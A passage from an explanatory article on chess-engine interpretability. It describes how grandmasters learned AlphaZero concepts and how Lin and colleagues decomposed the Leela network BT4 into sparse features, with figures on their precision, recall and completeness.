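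What the grandmasters learned is less clear. None of them studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison, so they may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less of a concern with players who routinely look for such moves. But the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because in the last round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

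The puzzles mostly involve familiar ideas in unusual combinations. In one, AlphaZero puts a bishop on g5 to provoke a pawn move to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3, where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. Provoking a weakness like this is a well-known trick, but here it has an unusual result, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying them, and two of four new ones afterwards.

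For another concept, AlphaZero prioritises space and active pieces over winning back a pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one. Schut and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's stronger moves here to how it prioritises concepts, which suggests that it weighs shared concepts differently from humans rather than using a concept they lack.

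The study doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's play the 13 concepts explain. An analyst could find out by adding each vector's value to a list of human concepts and seeing how much the completeness score rises.

### Breaking a Leela network into features

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to describe a network's whole computation, including the familiar parts. They studied BT4, a version of Leela that plays at grandmaster level without search. Each of its 15 layers has an attention component, which moves information between squares, and a second component (the MLP), which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a simpler replacement for each component. For the MLP, the replacement calculates

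z = the 30 largest entries of Wx + b, with all others set to zero,

ŷ = Vz + d,

where x is the component's input for one square, ŷ is the estimate of its output, and training chooses W, b, V and d. Each entry of z is a feature. The attention replacements have a similar limit. Each replacement has 16,384 features, which makes 491,520 in total. Since only 30 can be active on a square, it is easier to work out what each one responds to.

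The replacements preserve much of what the components compute. The average error was less than 30% of the size of the component's output, and the features accounted for more than 60% of the variance in every component. Explained variance is the stricter measure because it excludes the constant part of the output. Suppose an output is 9 in half of the positions and 11 in the rest, and the replacement gives 9.6 and 10.4. The error is about 6% of the output, but 36% of the variance is unexplained.

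Neither figure measures completeness. Lin and colleagues don't report how often BT4 would choose the same move with every component replaced. Small errors could build up over 15 layers, or could mostly affect information that doesn't influence the move.

They also don't report what share of the features they could name. They published names for 21 features, as a selection rather than a full list, and tested each name with a rule. Precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds. These are some of the results:

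| What the feature responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that the player's own king can reach | 100% | 54.9% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat of immediate mate by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The low recall for tactical features suggests that their names are too broad. The last feature is active for only a tenth of the threats that fit its description, so other features probably cover the rest. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides ideas more finely than their rules do. A surrogate that received only whether a mate threat exists would lose these distinctions, even though every part of the idea is familiar.

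Three chess players rated how consistently the features responded to something recognisable, on a scale from 1 to 5. MLP features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. Some features remained hard to interpret, and language models couldn't name features reliably. Lin and colleagues list several possible reasons, including errors in the replacements and people's limited ability to recognise patterns that cover the whole board.

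An example from Lin and colleagues shows how a familiar fact can affect a decision in a way nobody would think to list. White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When they switched off the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. Removing that pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. They trace the effect through features for the queen's protection and for threats from Black's rook, and conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defence here. "White has a pawn on g2" is a simple chess concept, but its effect on this decision depends on several other pieces.

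### New ideas or too many familiar ones

A large remainder could mean that an engine uses ideas that people lack, or that it combines familiar facts in more ways than anyone could state. The best evidence for new ideas is that four of the world's strongest players initially missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the puzzles. But Schut and colleagues had picked positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, so the low scores also reflect the puzzles' difficulty. The players improved after a few examples, which suggests that the ideas were close to ones they already had.

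The other explanation is plausible because concepts can combine in so many ways. The 209 concepts in the AlphaZero study form 21,736 pairs and about 1.5 million groups of three. A surrogate trained on 100,000 positions couldn't reliably learn a separate weight for each group. Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that a single choice can involve many features. For each of a position's two most likely moves, they took the 100 features with the most influence, and on average the two sets shared only about 13. Explaining why BT4 prefers one move to the other could therefore involve nearly 190 features, although that total depends on the researchers' choice of 100 as the cut-off.

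Both groups were likely to find what they were looking for, because Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that didn't seem new or that another network couldn't learn, and Lin and colleagues published features they could interpret. So neither sample shows what the unexplained part typically contains.

People may know a pattern that they have no name for. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one design for both Leela and Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. The paper reports that networks of this design learn features for forks and pins, and also for less well-known patterns. If such a pattern helps to predict human moves, players may already respond to it without having a name for it.

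The two explanations also overlap, because many chess concepts are themselves combinations. A fork, for example, is one piece attacking two others at once, a combination useful enough to have a name. The overlap matters less in practice than whether a short list of new terms would recover much of the remainder. Suppose the human concepts have an r² of 0.75. If one missing idea accounts for half of the remainder, adding it raises the score to 0.875. If the remainder instead consists of 1,000 independent combinations of equal importance, each adds only 0.00025, and a player who learned 100 of them would still be missing 90% of the remainder.

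On the evidence so far, most of the unexplained part seems to consist of many small combinations rather than a few big ideas. An analyst could test this by adding candidate concepts to the human list, singly and in small groups, and measuring how quickly the score rises on new positions.
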